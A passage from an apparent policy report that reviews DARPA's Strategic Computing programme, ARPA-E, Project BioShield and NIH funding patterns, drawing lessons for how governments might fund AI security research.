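| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a fighter pilot with navigation, tactics and equipment faults in real time | Produced some useful parts; DARPA ended it early |
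| Battle management | Navy | Assess both fleets, suggest and simulate options, and draft a plan | The Navy got two working planning systems |

The vehicle needed an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, with about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second. To see where it was going, the vehicle also needed computers at least 250 times as fast as ordinary ones and small enough to fit on board.

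DARPA began developing the products at the same time as the research they depended on. The engineers building the vehicle had to use technology they could already buy and leave room in the design for inventions that might never be made. Kahn expected researchers to find out which products were possible, while Cooper expected them to choose their problems based on what the products required. According to Roland and Shiman, the two men never settled the disagreement, and both left in 1985.

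### Why the budget fell short

The plan was to spend $95 million in fiscal 1985 and $150 million a year after that. The programme received $68 million in 1985, $116 million in 1986, $102 million in 1987 and $132 million in 1988, its best-funded year. This was 77% of the planned funding for those four years. By comparison, fusion research received 29% of what its "aggressive" path required.

The 1985 shortfall came largely from moving research on a new chip material to President Reagan's missile defence programme, where it continued. The 1986 cuts were more damaging. Congress cut defence research funding, and then the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a balanced-budget law, forced automatic cuts across the government. Reagan exempted missile defence and military pay, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb their share. DARPA's research offices were cut by an average of 27%, while the offices closest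 to the armed services fared far better. Congress also reserved $12 million of Strategic Computing's reduced budget for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

DARPA's new leaders had other interests too. James Tegnalia, the acting director, preferred weapons to computers and held back some of Strategic Computing's money. Robert Duncan, who took over in 1986, was keen on an aircraft that could fly to the edge of space, which cost $100 million in 1987, about as much as the whole Strategic Computing programme. Tegnalia and others doubted the AI work, but the budget fell before most of its projects had reached a decisive test.

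Strategic Computing's AI managers spread the cuts evenly, and Carnegie Mellon bought one robot vehicle instead of five. Stephen Squires, who ran the research on computer design, instead closed whole projects to protect the best prototypes. He also offered to help the missile defence office with its own computing. In return, the office contributed $15 million in 1987 and a total of $209 million by 1992. That total was more than the whole programme received in any single year.

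Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who became head of the computing office in late 1987, made the deepest cuts to AI. He thought machine intelligence was possible in principle but that the field lacked the necessary ideas. He compared spending more on existing methods to trying to row to the moon. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him three years of progress, he told them he "didn't see any new ideas". The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and he ended the land vehicle project.

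In hindsight, Schwartz was right about a lot. He cut expert systems, which never became the general-purpose tools DARPA had hoped for, and funded parallel computers and neural networks, the combination modern AI runs on. But his arrival was as dangerous for researchers as a bad vote in Congress, because DARPA's freedom to stop projects early, which made the agency more flexible, also made their jobs less secure.

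### What a billion dollars bought

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. It did not get the broad machine intelligence that Kahn had wanted. But one of the programme's Navy systems, which tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific, did in ninety minutes what had taken staff fifteen hours. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a program that could recognise 1,000 spoken words with 95% accuracy, though processing the speech took ten times as long as speaking it. DARPA estimated that by late 1988 the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science.

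Some enthusiasts have claimed that a later product, a system for planning military transport, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim but give no calculation. They judge that Strategic Computing probably used its money at least as well as most government research programmes, but that it failed as a coordinated attempt to build intelligent machines.

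The programme ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked for a final account. By then DARPA had moved much of its computing research into a new programme for very fast computers, which had different goals. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's projects fail. They argue that this encourages officials to promise too much at the start and say little at the end, and that Congress should require a review of any programme this large. An agency that tolerates failure and can drop a project quietly may miss the chance to learn from it, particularly if the manager who ran it has left.

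### ARPA-E, an agency without an army

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the Department of Energy, works much like DARPA. Its programme directors serve three-year terms, set milestones and can stop projects that miss them. But the department does not buy power stations or car batteries, so ARPA-E has to find private companies to take up its inventions.

A National Academies committee proposed ARPA-E in 2005, and Congress authorised the agency in 2007, along with $300 million for fiscal 2008. It received no money until the stimulus act provided $400 million in February 2009. Its funding then fell sharply almost as soon as it opened, with nothing new from Congress for 2010 and $180 million for 2011.

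The first Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E in its fiscal 2018 budget, arguing that private companies could do the agency's work. The House agreed at first. Senate appropriators "definitively rejected this short-sighted proposal", according to ITIF (2017), and Congress gave the agency more money than the year before. The White House asked to close it in each of the next three years, and each time Congress increased its budget.

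| Fiscal year | White House request | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Close the agency | $353 million |
| 2019 | Close the agency | $366 million |
| 2020 | Close the agency | $425 million |
| 2021 | Close the agency | $427 million |
| 2026 | About $200 million | About $350 million |
| 2027 | About $200 million | $300 million in the House committee's bill; no final decision |

The second Trump administration has tried to shrink the agency instead, and has had more success. It requested a 57% cut for fiscal 2026, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?* The House subcommittee proposed $350 million, which was $110 million less than the previous year according to Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025). The final act gave ARPA-E about $350 million, a 24% cut, while cutting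 the National Science Foundation by only 3%.

The 2027 request would cut another $150 million from ARPA-E. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' summary, *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*, explains that it would also shift the agency towards AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals and away from reducing emissions. E&E News' *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* reported that House appropriators rejected some of the steepest energy cuts the White House wanted. But their $300 million for ARPA-E, listed in *Appropriations Update*, is 14% less than in 2026.

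### Judging a programme before its results

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an independent review that Congress had ordered, came out three weeks after the White House published its full proposal to close the agency. ARPA-E had been making grants for less than eight years, and a new energy technology can take decades to reach the market. *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress* (Ambrose, 2017) reported that it was too early to tell whether ARPA-E would transform energy technology.

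The National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E looked for early signs of progress. It studied how the agency chose and managed projects, and examined some in detail. About half of the projects had led to journal articles, 13% had produced patents and about a quarter had attracted further funding. The committee also considered effects that are harder to measure, such as whether ARPA-E had brought together new groups of researchers or changed attitudes in the energy industry.

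ARPA-E was already collecting similar figures. By early 2017 it had spent more than $1.5 billion on over 580 projects. Its teams had formed 56 companies, 68 teams had found other government partners, and 74 had together raised more than $1.8 billion from private investors. The agency acknowledged that no single measure could fully show its success.

Only about one team in eight had received any private investment. Investors prefer technologies they can sell soon, so a manager who wanted to attract more of their money would choose safer projects. The agency's opponents can also ask why the government needs to pay at all if investors are willing to put $1.8 billion into these technologies. The committee answered that the projects were too risky and too early-stage to attract much private money at first, according to E&E News' *National Academies tout research program Trump wants to kill*. That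 is plausible, but proving it would require knowing what happened to similar projects that ARPA-E turned down.

The committee concluded that the agency "is not failing and is not in need of reform", and warned that pressure for short-term successes could do harm. It was more cautious about the ARPA model itself. It praised the authority that ARPA-E gives its programme directors and their close management of projects, but said that an agency could fail with these features or succeed without them. The National Academies had themselves proposed creating ARPA-E, so they were not entirely disinterested.

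AI security managers could use similar measures, and might get useful answers sooner, because a company can add a new defence to its product within months. Outside testers can then measure how much longer it takes them to break in. A manager could report the added time to Congress every year, along with the number of companies using the defence. Both figures are closer to the purpose of the research than a count of patents or start-ups.

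### Does the model need a powerful customer?

The military has helped to protect DARPA as a whole. The agency is a small part of a very large defence budget, and its supporters can point to stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and the internet. Within DARPA, protection has varied widely between projects. The Army was enthusiastic about a battle-planning system that DARPA added to Strategic Computing in the mid-1980s, and Schwartz kept it. He ended the land vehicle, which interested the Army much less.

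Customer interest alone may not explain the different outcomes, because the projects with keen customers were also the ones whose technology worked. Planning suited the expert systems of the 1980s, while computer vision was not good enough to drive a vehicle across open country. DARPA also ended the pilot's associate, even though the Air Force was an attentive customer and two groups of companies paid half the project's costs in the hope of winning a fighter contract.

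Later DARPA directors made the link with customers more formal. Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2009, often agreed to fund a project only if one of the armed services set aside money in its future budget to continue it, according to an essay by the Good Science Project. This requirement gives a research team funding after DARPA's money runs out, but it excludes ideas that no service wants yet, which most need an agency like DARPA. According to the essay, neither approach is right or wrong, and every agency of this kind serves some customer.

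ARPA-E shows that such an agency can last for years without a customer inside the government. Universities and companies in many states receive its grants, and it had influential supporters in the Senate from both parties. This support was enough to defeat four proposals to close it, but not to prevent a 24% cut. When DARPA lost funding for one programme, it could find money in another, as Squires did when he turned to the missile defence office. ARPA-E has no related office that is as well funded and has a use for its work.

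### DARPA's AI security research

DARPA now funds AI security research with a clear military purpose. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, March 2025) describes a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). Researchers have shown many ways to trick AI systems, but mostly in laboratories where they control the data and the system. SABER is meant to find out which attacks would work on real military equipment.

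DARPA wants to build an AI red team, a group of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that the team would test self-directed aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. In February 2026 BAE Systems, a defence company, won a $3.9 million contract to develop tools and techniques for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract is worth almost 40% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

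DARPA has spent more on using AI to protect ordinary software. It set aside $29.5 million in prizes for its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used programs. The challenge ended in August 2025.

SABER would probably have met Senator Mansfield's test of military relevance, and the armed forces have a reason to care about the results because the equipment will soon enter service. Some of its methods may also help civilian testers, because an attacker can corrupt a company's training data in much the same way as an army's. But the military has little reason to pay for tests of whether a public chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent, or to keep a team of testers together after a four-year programme ends. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do that work without the Pentagon's budget.

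## Project BioShield and preparation for biological threats

After letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans in 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and treatments for anthrax, smallpox and other possible weapons, which it calls medical countermeasures. In 2003 Congress set aside about $5.6 billion to buy them over ten years, in a programme called Project BioShield. Unlike DARPA's projects, which can end up in aircraft and vehicles that the armed forces use every day, a vaccine against a germ weapon may expire in a warehouse because nobody ever attacks. AI security research also prepares for attacks that may never happen.

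### A product with one buyer

Anthrax and smallpox are too rare to support ordinary drug sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, a review of the programme's first decade, drug companies therefore saw little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a treatment for either. The US government was the only likely large customer, and companies could not know whether it would buy their product or at what price.

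Suppose an anthrax treatment would cost $300 million to develop and another $50 million to manufacture in the quantity the government wants. The company needs $350 million to break even. But once it has spent the $300 million, the government can offer $60 million, and the company would do better to accept than to sell nothing. A company that foresees this won't start. Companies had reason to fear this. In October 2001, after threatening to buy copies from other manufacturers, the government got Bayer to cut the price of Cipro, an antibiotic that treats anthrax, by almost half.

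The risk of failure raises the necessary price much further. If only one such project in four succeeds, a company needs about $1.25 billion for each successful product to make up for the failures. A legislator who sees only the successful product might call that profiteering.

### A promise to buy

Congress funded Project BioShield before it passed the law setting up the programme. An appropriations act in autumn 2003 provided $5.593 billion, and President George W. Bush signed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could commit $3.418 billion of the money in fiscal 2004 to 2008 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The other $2.175 billion, plus anything left over from the first period, was for fiscal 2009 to 2013.

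The Department of Homeland Security first had to decide that a germ, chemical or type of radiation posed a "material threat" to the country. HHS could then agree to buy a fixed number of doses at a fixed price, up to eight years before it expected delivery. The product did not need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at that point, as long as the evidence suggested that it would qualify in time. Under the original terms, the company received no payment until it delivered a substantial part of the order.

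The guarantee dealt with the problem of a single buyer because the government agreed on the price before the company spent its money. Investors could also see that Congress had already provided the funds. But the company still had to pay for development and would bear the whole loss if the product failed.

### The VaxGen contract

In November 2004 HHS signed its first BioShield contract, worth $877.5 million, with VaxGen, a small California company. VaxGen agreed to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006) reported a GAO official's warning that HHS had signed before VaxGen finished testing whether the vaccine was safe and produced an immune response, and that the contract left little room for delay.

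The FDA then stopped a trial of the vaccine, VaxGen missed the deadline to restart it, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006. GAO's *Project BioShield* (2007) found that HHS had made the award too early, when VaxGen had not yet solved many critical manufacturing problems.

Payment on delivery protected taxpayers, since VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements that HHS required. But the government had lost two years and still had no new vaccine, and some of the older vaccine in its stockpile was due to start expiring in 2008. GAO also doubted whether the country could build a lasting countermeasure industry, according to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management*. A small company could not survive many failures like this one, and large companies had mostly stayed away.

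### Paying for the stage before purchase

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for early research and BioShield paid for finished doses. In between, a company had to run large trials and learn to manufacture the product reliably, which is the stage where VaxGen failed. In December 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in HHS, to pay for this stage. The same law allowed the government to pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones.

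In the earlier example, BARDA might pay $300 million for each of four attempts and then $50 million to manufacture the one that works. The total is $1.25 billion, the same as the guaranteed price a company would need, but the government now pays for the three failures. Small companies can take part, and officials can save money by ending weak projects early. However, the failures appear in the government's accounts, where critics can find them.

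Congress paid for BARDA's work on these threats largely by taking money from the BioShield fund. Between 2009 and 2013 it transferred $1.825 billion to BARDA for development, $304 million to NIH for basic research and $137 million to prepare for pandemic flu. These transfers and two small early rescissions removed $2.291 billion from the fund, or 41% of the original sum.

Most of that money (93%) went to research on countermeasures and infectious diseases, and Congress cancelled only $25 million outright. But the guaranteed market for a company hoping to sell a finished vaccine had shrunk from $5.6 billion to $3.3 billion.

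The large unspent balance probably made the transfers easier. Few products were ready to buy, so HHS committed an average of $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million a year that Congress had provided for. A fund that has to wait for uncertain research will often hold a large balance, which appropriators can take without cutting current contracts. The deadline also seems to have affected purchases, since HHS made awards for five products in September 2013, the fund's last month.

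### What changed after 2013

Congress then switched to annual appropriations. It authorised $2.8 billion for fiscal 2014 to 2018, the same yearly average as before, but appropriated only $255 million for 2014. The appropriated money did not expire, so HHS could save it if no product was ready. BARDA received its own appropriation of $415 million.

In its discussion of the change, the Congressional Research Service reported that developers said a multi-year fund helped them attract investors and persuade their own managers to choose a countermeasure over other drugs. It also noted that the Defense Department and NASA buy complicated equipment over many years with annual funding, and that a longer advance appropriation gives later Congresses more time to take money out.

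Funding eventually recovered. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the budget request of the HHS agency that runs BARDA and the national stockpile, shows $850 million for BioShield in fiscal 2026. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than the original $560 million a year, but it is well above what HHS managed to spend on purchases a year in the first decade. Annual appropriations have therefore provided plenty of money but could not guarantee it in advance. For 2027 the administration asked for $725 million.

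### What the fund bought

| Threat | Product | Doses | Cost to 2013 | FDA-approved for any use when bought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Older vaccine | 28.75 million | $700 million | Yes |
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab, an antibody | 125,000 | $530 million | No |
| Anthrax | Immune globulin | 20,000, half as raw material | $224 million | No |
| Smallpox | Vaccine, now sold as Jynneos | 24 million | $652 million | No |
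| Smallpox | Antiviral, now sold as TPOXX | 1.7 million | $433 million | No |
| Botulism | Antitoxin | 200,000 | $476 million | No |
| Radiation | Four drugs | 5.9 million | $235 million | Yes |
| Nerve agents | Midazolam, for seizures | 1.5 million | $58 million | Yes |

According to an ASPR document, BioShield has supported 39 products since 2007. The document gives the number delivered as 27 in its text but 34 in its performance table, so the true figure is uncertain. BARDA's wider work, including flu vaccines and diagnostic tests, had contributed to 110 FDA approvals and clearances by March 2026.

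Infecting people with anthrax to test a drug would be unethical, so the FDA approved raxibacumab under its "animal rule", which accepts evidence of effectiveness from animals (*Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*).

Health workers used two of the products when mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread through the United States in 2022. They used Jynneos to protect people at risk, but most of the doses from the early contracts had expired, and the country ran short. Doctors also gave patients TPOXX, though in later trials it did not heal mpox lesions any faster than a placebo.

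In September 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported an Ebola outbreak that infected 64 people and killed 45. The United States sent tests and Inmazeb, an antibody treatment that BARDA had helped develop, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). Two months later Ethiopia had an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. HHS approved sending up to 2,500 doses of an experimental vaccine. Ethiopian researchers had vaccinated 527 people when the trial ended because there were no new cases. They learned about the vaccine's safety and the immune response it produces, but not whether it prevents the disease.

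In 2024, doctors used an antibody treatment from the stockpile to help save a Louisiana welder with anthrax. Uses like this show that the stockpile has had some value without a terrorist attack, but not that it would work at the scale of an attack.

### Money after each alarm

Congress wrote its main preparedness laws soon after emergencies. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) links the laws of 2002 and 2004 to the attacks of September 2001, and the law that created BARDA to those attacks and Hurricane Katrina. The government invested about $79 billion in civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*. Some programmes shrank as memories of the emergencies faded. Hospital preparedness grants, for example, fell from about $515 million a year in the early 2000s to $240 million in fiscal 2026.

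In December 2014, less than three months after doctors diagnosed a case of Ebola in Dallas, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola. By April 2016 the epidemic was nearly over and the Zika virus was spreading. Congress had not yet funded a response to Zika, so the Obama administration moved more than $500 million of the Ebola money to it.

COVID-19 led to a much larger surge in funding. Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme to develop vaccines and treatments, began in May 2020 with about $10 billion, almost twice the original ten-year BioShield fund. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $81.7 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not provide it. Axios (2024) reported that a March 2024 spending package took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money. The same package raised BARDA's budget by $65 million and the stockpile's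 by $15 million.

Emergency funding has fluctuated the most. BARDA's regular budget for advanced development grew from $950 million in fiscal 2023 to $1.05 billion in 2026. The administration's 2027 request would cut it by about 28%, after adjusting for salaries it wants to move to another account, and would end the hospital grants. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, asked instead for $1.4 billion for BARDA and $1 billion for BioShield. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't reward preparedness may help explain why so much of the lobbying comes from an industry with a financial stake.

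HHS also has to send Congress a five-year budget plan for countermeasures every March. The plan published in July 2026 was the first since March 2024. It estimates a need of $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029, which is $33.5 billion more than the agencies would get if funding stayed at the level the President proposed for 2026. Congress gave BARDA and the stockpile more than he proposed, and using those amounts would reduce the gap by about $2 billion. The estimate does not account for competing priorities. BARDA's share would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, and appropriators can learn little from such a large increase about what to fund first.

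Parts of the law behind these programmes have lapsed. House and Senate committees approved rival renewal bills in July 2023, according to Citeline's *US FDA Gets Wanted Pathogen Program, Manufacturers Get Longer BARDA Contracts*, but Congress never agreed on one. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced another bipartisan attempt in a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, and blamed the lapse for uncertainty among agencies and suppliers. Like H.R. 9363, the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January.

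Funding has continued despite the lapse. BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile rest on provisions that ASPR lists as "indefinite", and Congress increased funding for all three in 2026. A programme can evidently keep growing for years after its authorised spending levels expire. This suggests that CAISI's supporters should care more about its appropriation than about the sum in H.R. 9363.

### The mRNA cancellations

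In 2025 the executive branch ended a large group of vaccine projects without a vote in Congress. In May HHS revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine (The Cancer Letter, *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*). On 5 August HHS (2025) announced it was winding down BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. These vaccines instruct the body to make a harmless piece of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it, and manufacturers can redesign them quickly when a new virus appears.

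The August decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025), HHS terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from other contracts, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reported that some contracts in their final stages could continue, but HHS would start no new mRNA projects.

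Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. That is a poor summary of the evidence on COVID-19, because the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death even though protection against infection faded within months. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong", and his colleague Peter Hotez warned that companies might stop seeing the government as a reliable backer, according to AJMC, a medical news outlet.

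DARPA also stops projects early, but usually because they have missed a milestone or lost their customer. HHS chose which projects to cancel by their technology, so a team could lose its contract while meeting every target. A long appropriation would not have prevented the cancellations, because Congress had not withdrawn the money. The government can normally end a federal contract for its own convenience, in which case it pays the company's costs so far but not the profit the company expected.

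### Did companies respond to the guarantee?

At first BioShield attracted mostly small companies, and Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* noted that the programme had failed to draw in the big drug makers. Amgen, Sanofi and Pfizer won contracts in 2013, but for drugs that already had other uses. A guarantee worth hundreds of millions of dollars can transform a small company, but a large one can often earn more from a drug for a common disease.

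Direct payments for development were better at attracting large firms. In 2013 BARDA invested $403 million in four companies, including GSK, AstraZeneca and Roche, to work on seven possible antibiotics, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. But this is weak evidence about drugs against biological weapons, because hospitals also buy antibiotics.

The number of products BioShield had supported rose from 12 in 2013, when its ten-year fund ended, to 39 by 2025, although the two counts cover slightly different periods. This is rough evidence that companies didn't need a long commitment to stay. However, BARDA's development budget more than doubled over the same years, so companies needed less of their own money and perhaps cared less about a distant purchase. The early guarantee may also have built up the firms that stayed. The record therefore can't show that a ten-year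 fund was necessary, but it suggests that annual funding can sustain an industry when the government shares the cost of development and keeps renewing its support.

### Stockpiles or research?

Critics have complained that BioShield bought stockpiles instead of paying for research. The original law did limit the fund to purchases, and HHS spent $700 million of it on an anthrax vaccine that already existed. By 2013 BioShield had bought products for only five of the fourteen threats on the government's list, leaving out plague and Ebola, among others.

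However, about 70% of what HHS spent on purchases up to 2013 went to five products that the FDA had not approved when HHS bought them. Companies had to finish developing these products to earn the full price, so some of the purchase money in effect rewarded research. NIH was also funding earlier research. Congress still partly accepted the criticism, first by moving BioShield money to BARDA and then, in 2013, by letting the health secretary move up to $1.4 billion more over the next five years.

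Stockpiles also have a cost that research does not, because drugs expire and must be replaced. BioShield usually pays for the first purchase, and the national stockpile's annual budget pays for replacements after FDA approval. ASPR moved two products to that budget in fiscal 2025 and expects to move up to eleven more by 2029. Replacing all thirteen would cost $947 million in 2029, almost as much as the stockpile's 2026 budget of $1 billion, which also pays for everything else in the stockpile.

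ASPR warns that some products "may be lost" without the money, because their makers have no other customers. The country would then have paid to invent a treatment that nobody manufactures. Successful development creates this funding cliff, and the 2004 promise to buy did not prevent it.

### Would a guarantee work for AI security?

A government could promise to buy a defence against prompt injection if the defence withstood expert attacks for a set time. But companies already want such a defence for their own products, so its developers need a guaranteed customer less than an anthrax vaccine maker did. A guarantee might be more useful for protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services, since few organisations would pay for security that strong.

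The contract would be hard to write because AI models and the attacks on them change within months. Anthrax bacteria change slowly, so HHS could describe in 2004 what it wanted in 2007, but a company could meet a three-year-old specification for an AI defence with a product that no longer protected anyone. VaxGen's failure also shows the risk of promising a large purchase before anyone knows whether the method works. The government could instead pay several teams to develop and test defences, and offer purchase contracts only to those that pass. More projects would visibly fail, but another VaxGen would be less likely. The government would also need a budget for updating whatever it bought, since a defence against AI attacks would probably go out of date much sooner than a vaccine.

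## Medical research at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) did early research on BioShield's vaccines and drugs, but most of its work concerns ordinary diseases and basic biology. It spends more than 80% of its budget of about $47 billion a year on outside researchers, mostly at universities. Since 1998 the government has tried to give this research more money or longer commitments. It has doubled the NIH budget over five years, set money aside for ten years, and paid for whole grants at the start.

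Most NIH grants last several years, but NIH has traditionally paid for them one year at a time. In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Jeremy Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, compares each new award to a mortgage, because the agency has to pay the remaining instalments from later budgets. He estimates that about three-quarters of the agency's grant money is already committed when the fiscal year begins.

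Suppose an agency has $100 million a year, and each of its grants lasts five years and costs $1 million a year. It can support 100 grants at once. Twenty end every year, so it can start 20 new ones. The other $80 million is already committed to the 80 grants that continue.

### Doubling the budget

Between fiscal 1998 and 2003, with support from both parties, Congress doubled NIH's budget from under $14 billion to about $27 billion. It used five ordinary annual appropriations and made no funding commitment for the sixth year. Growth dropped from about 15% a year to about 3% in 2004, and then to almost nothing. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the budget shrank for about a decade.

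The share of applications that NIH funded rose a little during the doubling. Within a couple of years after the doubling ended, that share had fallen from more than 30% to about 20%, and it has stayed near that level even though Congress resumed steady budget increases in 2016.

The end of rapid growth did not have to hurt applicants this much. If Congress added $20 million a year to the example budget for five years, the agency could make 40 new grants in each of those years. It could keep making 40 a year once the budget levelled off at $200 million, because the first of the extra grants would then be ending.

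Inflation disrupts this because the agency funds existing grants first. If research costs rise by 3% and the budget stays at $200 million, the agency can support 194 grants instead of 200. It has already promised to continue 160, so new grants fall from 40 to 34, a 15% cut.

During the doubling, many institutes also put some of the extra money into larger awards for team projects that cost several million dollars each. Berg thinks these projects also kept success rates from rising to a level that might have looked bad politically.

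The number of applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended. While the budget was growing, universities had built laboratories and hired researchers, often counting on future grants to help pay for them. The new researchers needed grants of their own, and many who were turned down applied again. In the example, the success rate falls from 33% (40 grants for 120 applications) to 20% (34 grants for 170 applications).

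Berg built a model that predicts grant success rates from past budgets alone. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.83 with the actual rates and reproduce the sharp fall after 2003. But the model predicted a surge in applications starting in 2022 that did not happen, so universities may now respond to budgets differently.

Young researchers were vulnerable when the growth stopped because they had no earlier grant to support them while they reapplied. By the mid-2000s, scientists won their first major NIH grant at an average age of about 42, several years older than in 1980. That rise began long before the doubling, so the flat budgets can't be its main cause, but five years of rapid growth had not reversed it. In the late 2000s, NIH began to give first-time applicants an advantage.

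### A ten-year fund for brain research

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set aside about $4.8 billion for NIH for fiscal 2017 to 2026 and specified how much each programme would get each year. Congress still had to release each instalment in an appropriations act, but the instalments did not count against that year's spending limits, so appropriators had little to gain by refusing them. BioShield's ten-year fund had no such schedule, and Congress moved much of it to other uses.

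About $1.5 billion of the 21st Century Cures Act money was for the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for mapping the brain and recording its activity. Congress also approves a base budget for BRAIN each year through ten of NIH's institutes.

| Fiscal year | Base budget | Cures Act money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
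| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | $234 million | – | $234 million |

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's funding trouble began in 2023, its best-funded year. Its *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that the Cures instalment rose by $298 million that year, while Congress cut the base by $238 million. BRAIN still received $60 million more than the year before, so the cut did no immediate harm, and appropriators could use the $238 million elsewhere.

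The next instalment was $278 million smaller, as the 2016 law had specified. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that President Biden's budget and a Senate report both recommended keeping BRAIN at $680 million. To do that, Congress would have had to raise the base from $230 million to $508 million in a year when it had agreed to hold domestic spending nearly flat. The money would have had to come from other programmes, and the final law kept the base at $230 million.

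The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 kept NIH funding level, with the Cures account as the main exception. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the law cut the account to its scheduled amount, reducing funding for brain research and precision medicine by $280 million. Of that cut, $81 million fell on the BRAIN Initiative.

From 2023 to 2026, BRAIN received $908 million from the Cures Act. Over the same four years, its base budget totalled $948 million less than it would have if Congress had kept it at the 2022 level. The programme therefore received about $40 million less than it would have from a flat base budget alone. Congress kept its ten-year promise to the programme but offset the benefit through the annual budget, which the promise did not cover. Congress might have cut the base budget even without the Cures money, so the fund may still have helped.

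BRAIN's managers kept paying for existing projects after the 2024 cut but cancelled or ended several planned grant competitions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*. In a letter published by the International OCD Foundation (2025), supporters of the programme wrote that BRAIN had funded half of the proposals it received in 2024 and would fund fewer than 20% in 2025.

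The Cures fund paid BRAIN its last instalment, $195 million, in fiscal 2026. The House's 2027 bill contained no direct Cures money, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If the base stays at $234 million, BRAIN will lose 45% of its budget in one year. In 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That amount would restore the base to its 2022 level. As of early December, Congress had not settled the figure.

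The law included this funding cliff from the start. Ten years' notice gave managers time to plan for it but didn't lead Congress to replace the money. An even schedule of about $151 million a year would have avoided the 2023 peak that made the base so easy to cut, though the programme would still have faced a drop at the end.

### Paying for whole grants at the start

In the summer of 2025 NIH began committing half of its budget for new research project grants to awards that it would pay in full at the start. NIH argued that this would make its budget more flexible, because continuing projects would no longer tie up so much of each year's appropriation. That is true once the change is complete, but the transition is expensive because the agency has to pay the remaining instalments on its old grants and the whole cost of its new ones from the same budget.

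If the agency in the example switches completely, each new grant costs it $5 million instead of $1 million in the first year.

| Year of the switch | Cost of older grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $80 million | $20 million | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | $80 million | $20 million | 4 | 84 |
| 2 | $60 million | $40 million | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | $40 million | $60 million | 12 | 64 |
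| 4 | $20 million | $80 million | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | – | $100 million | 20 | 60 |

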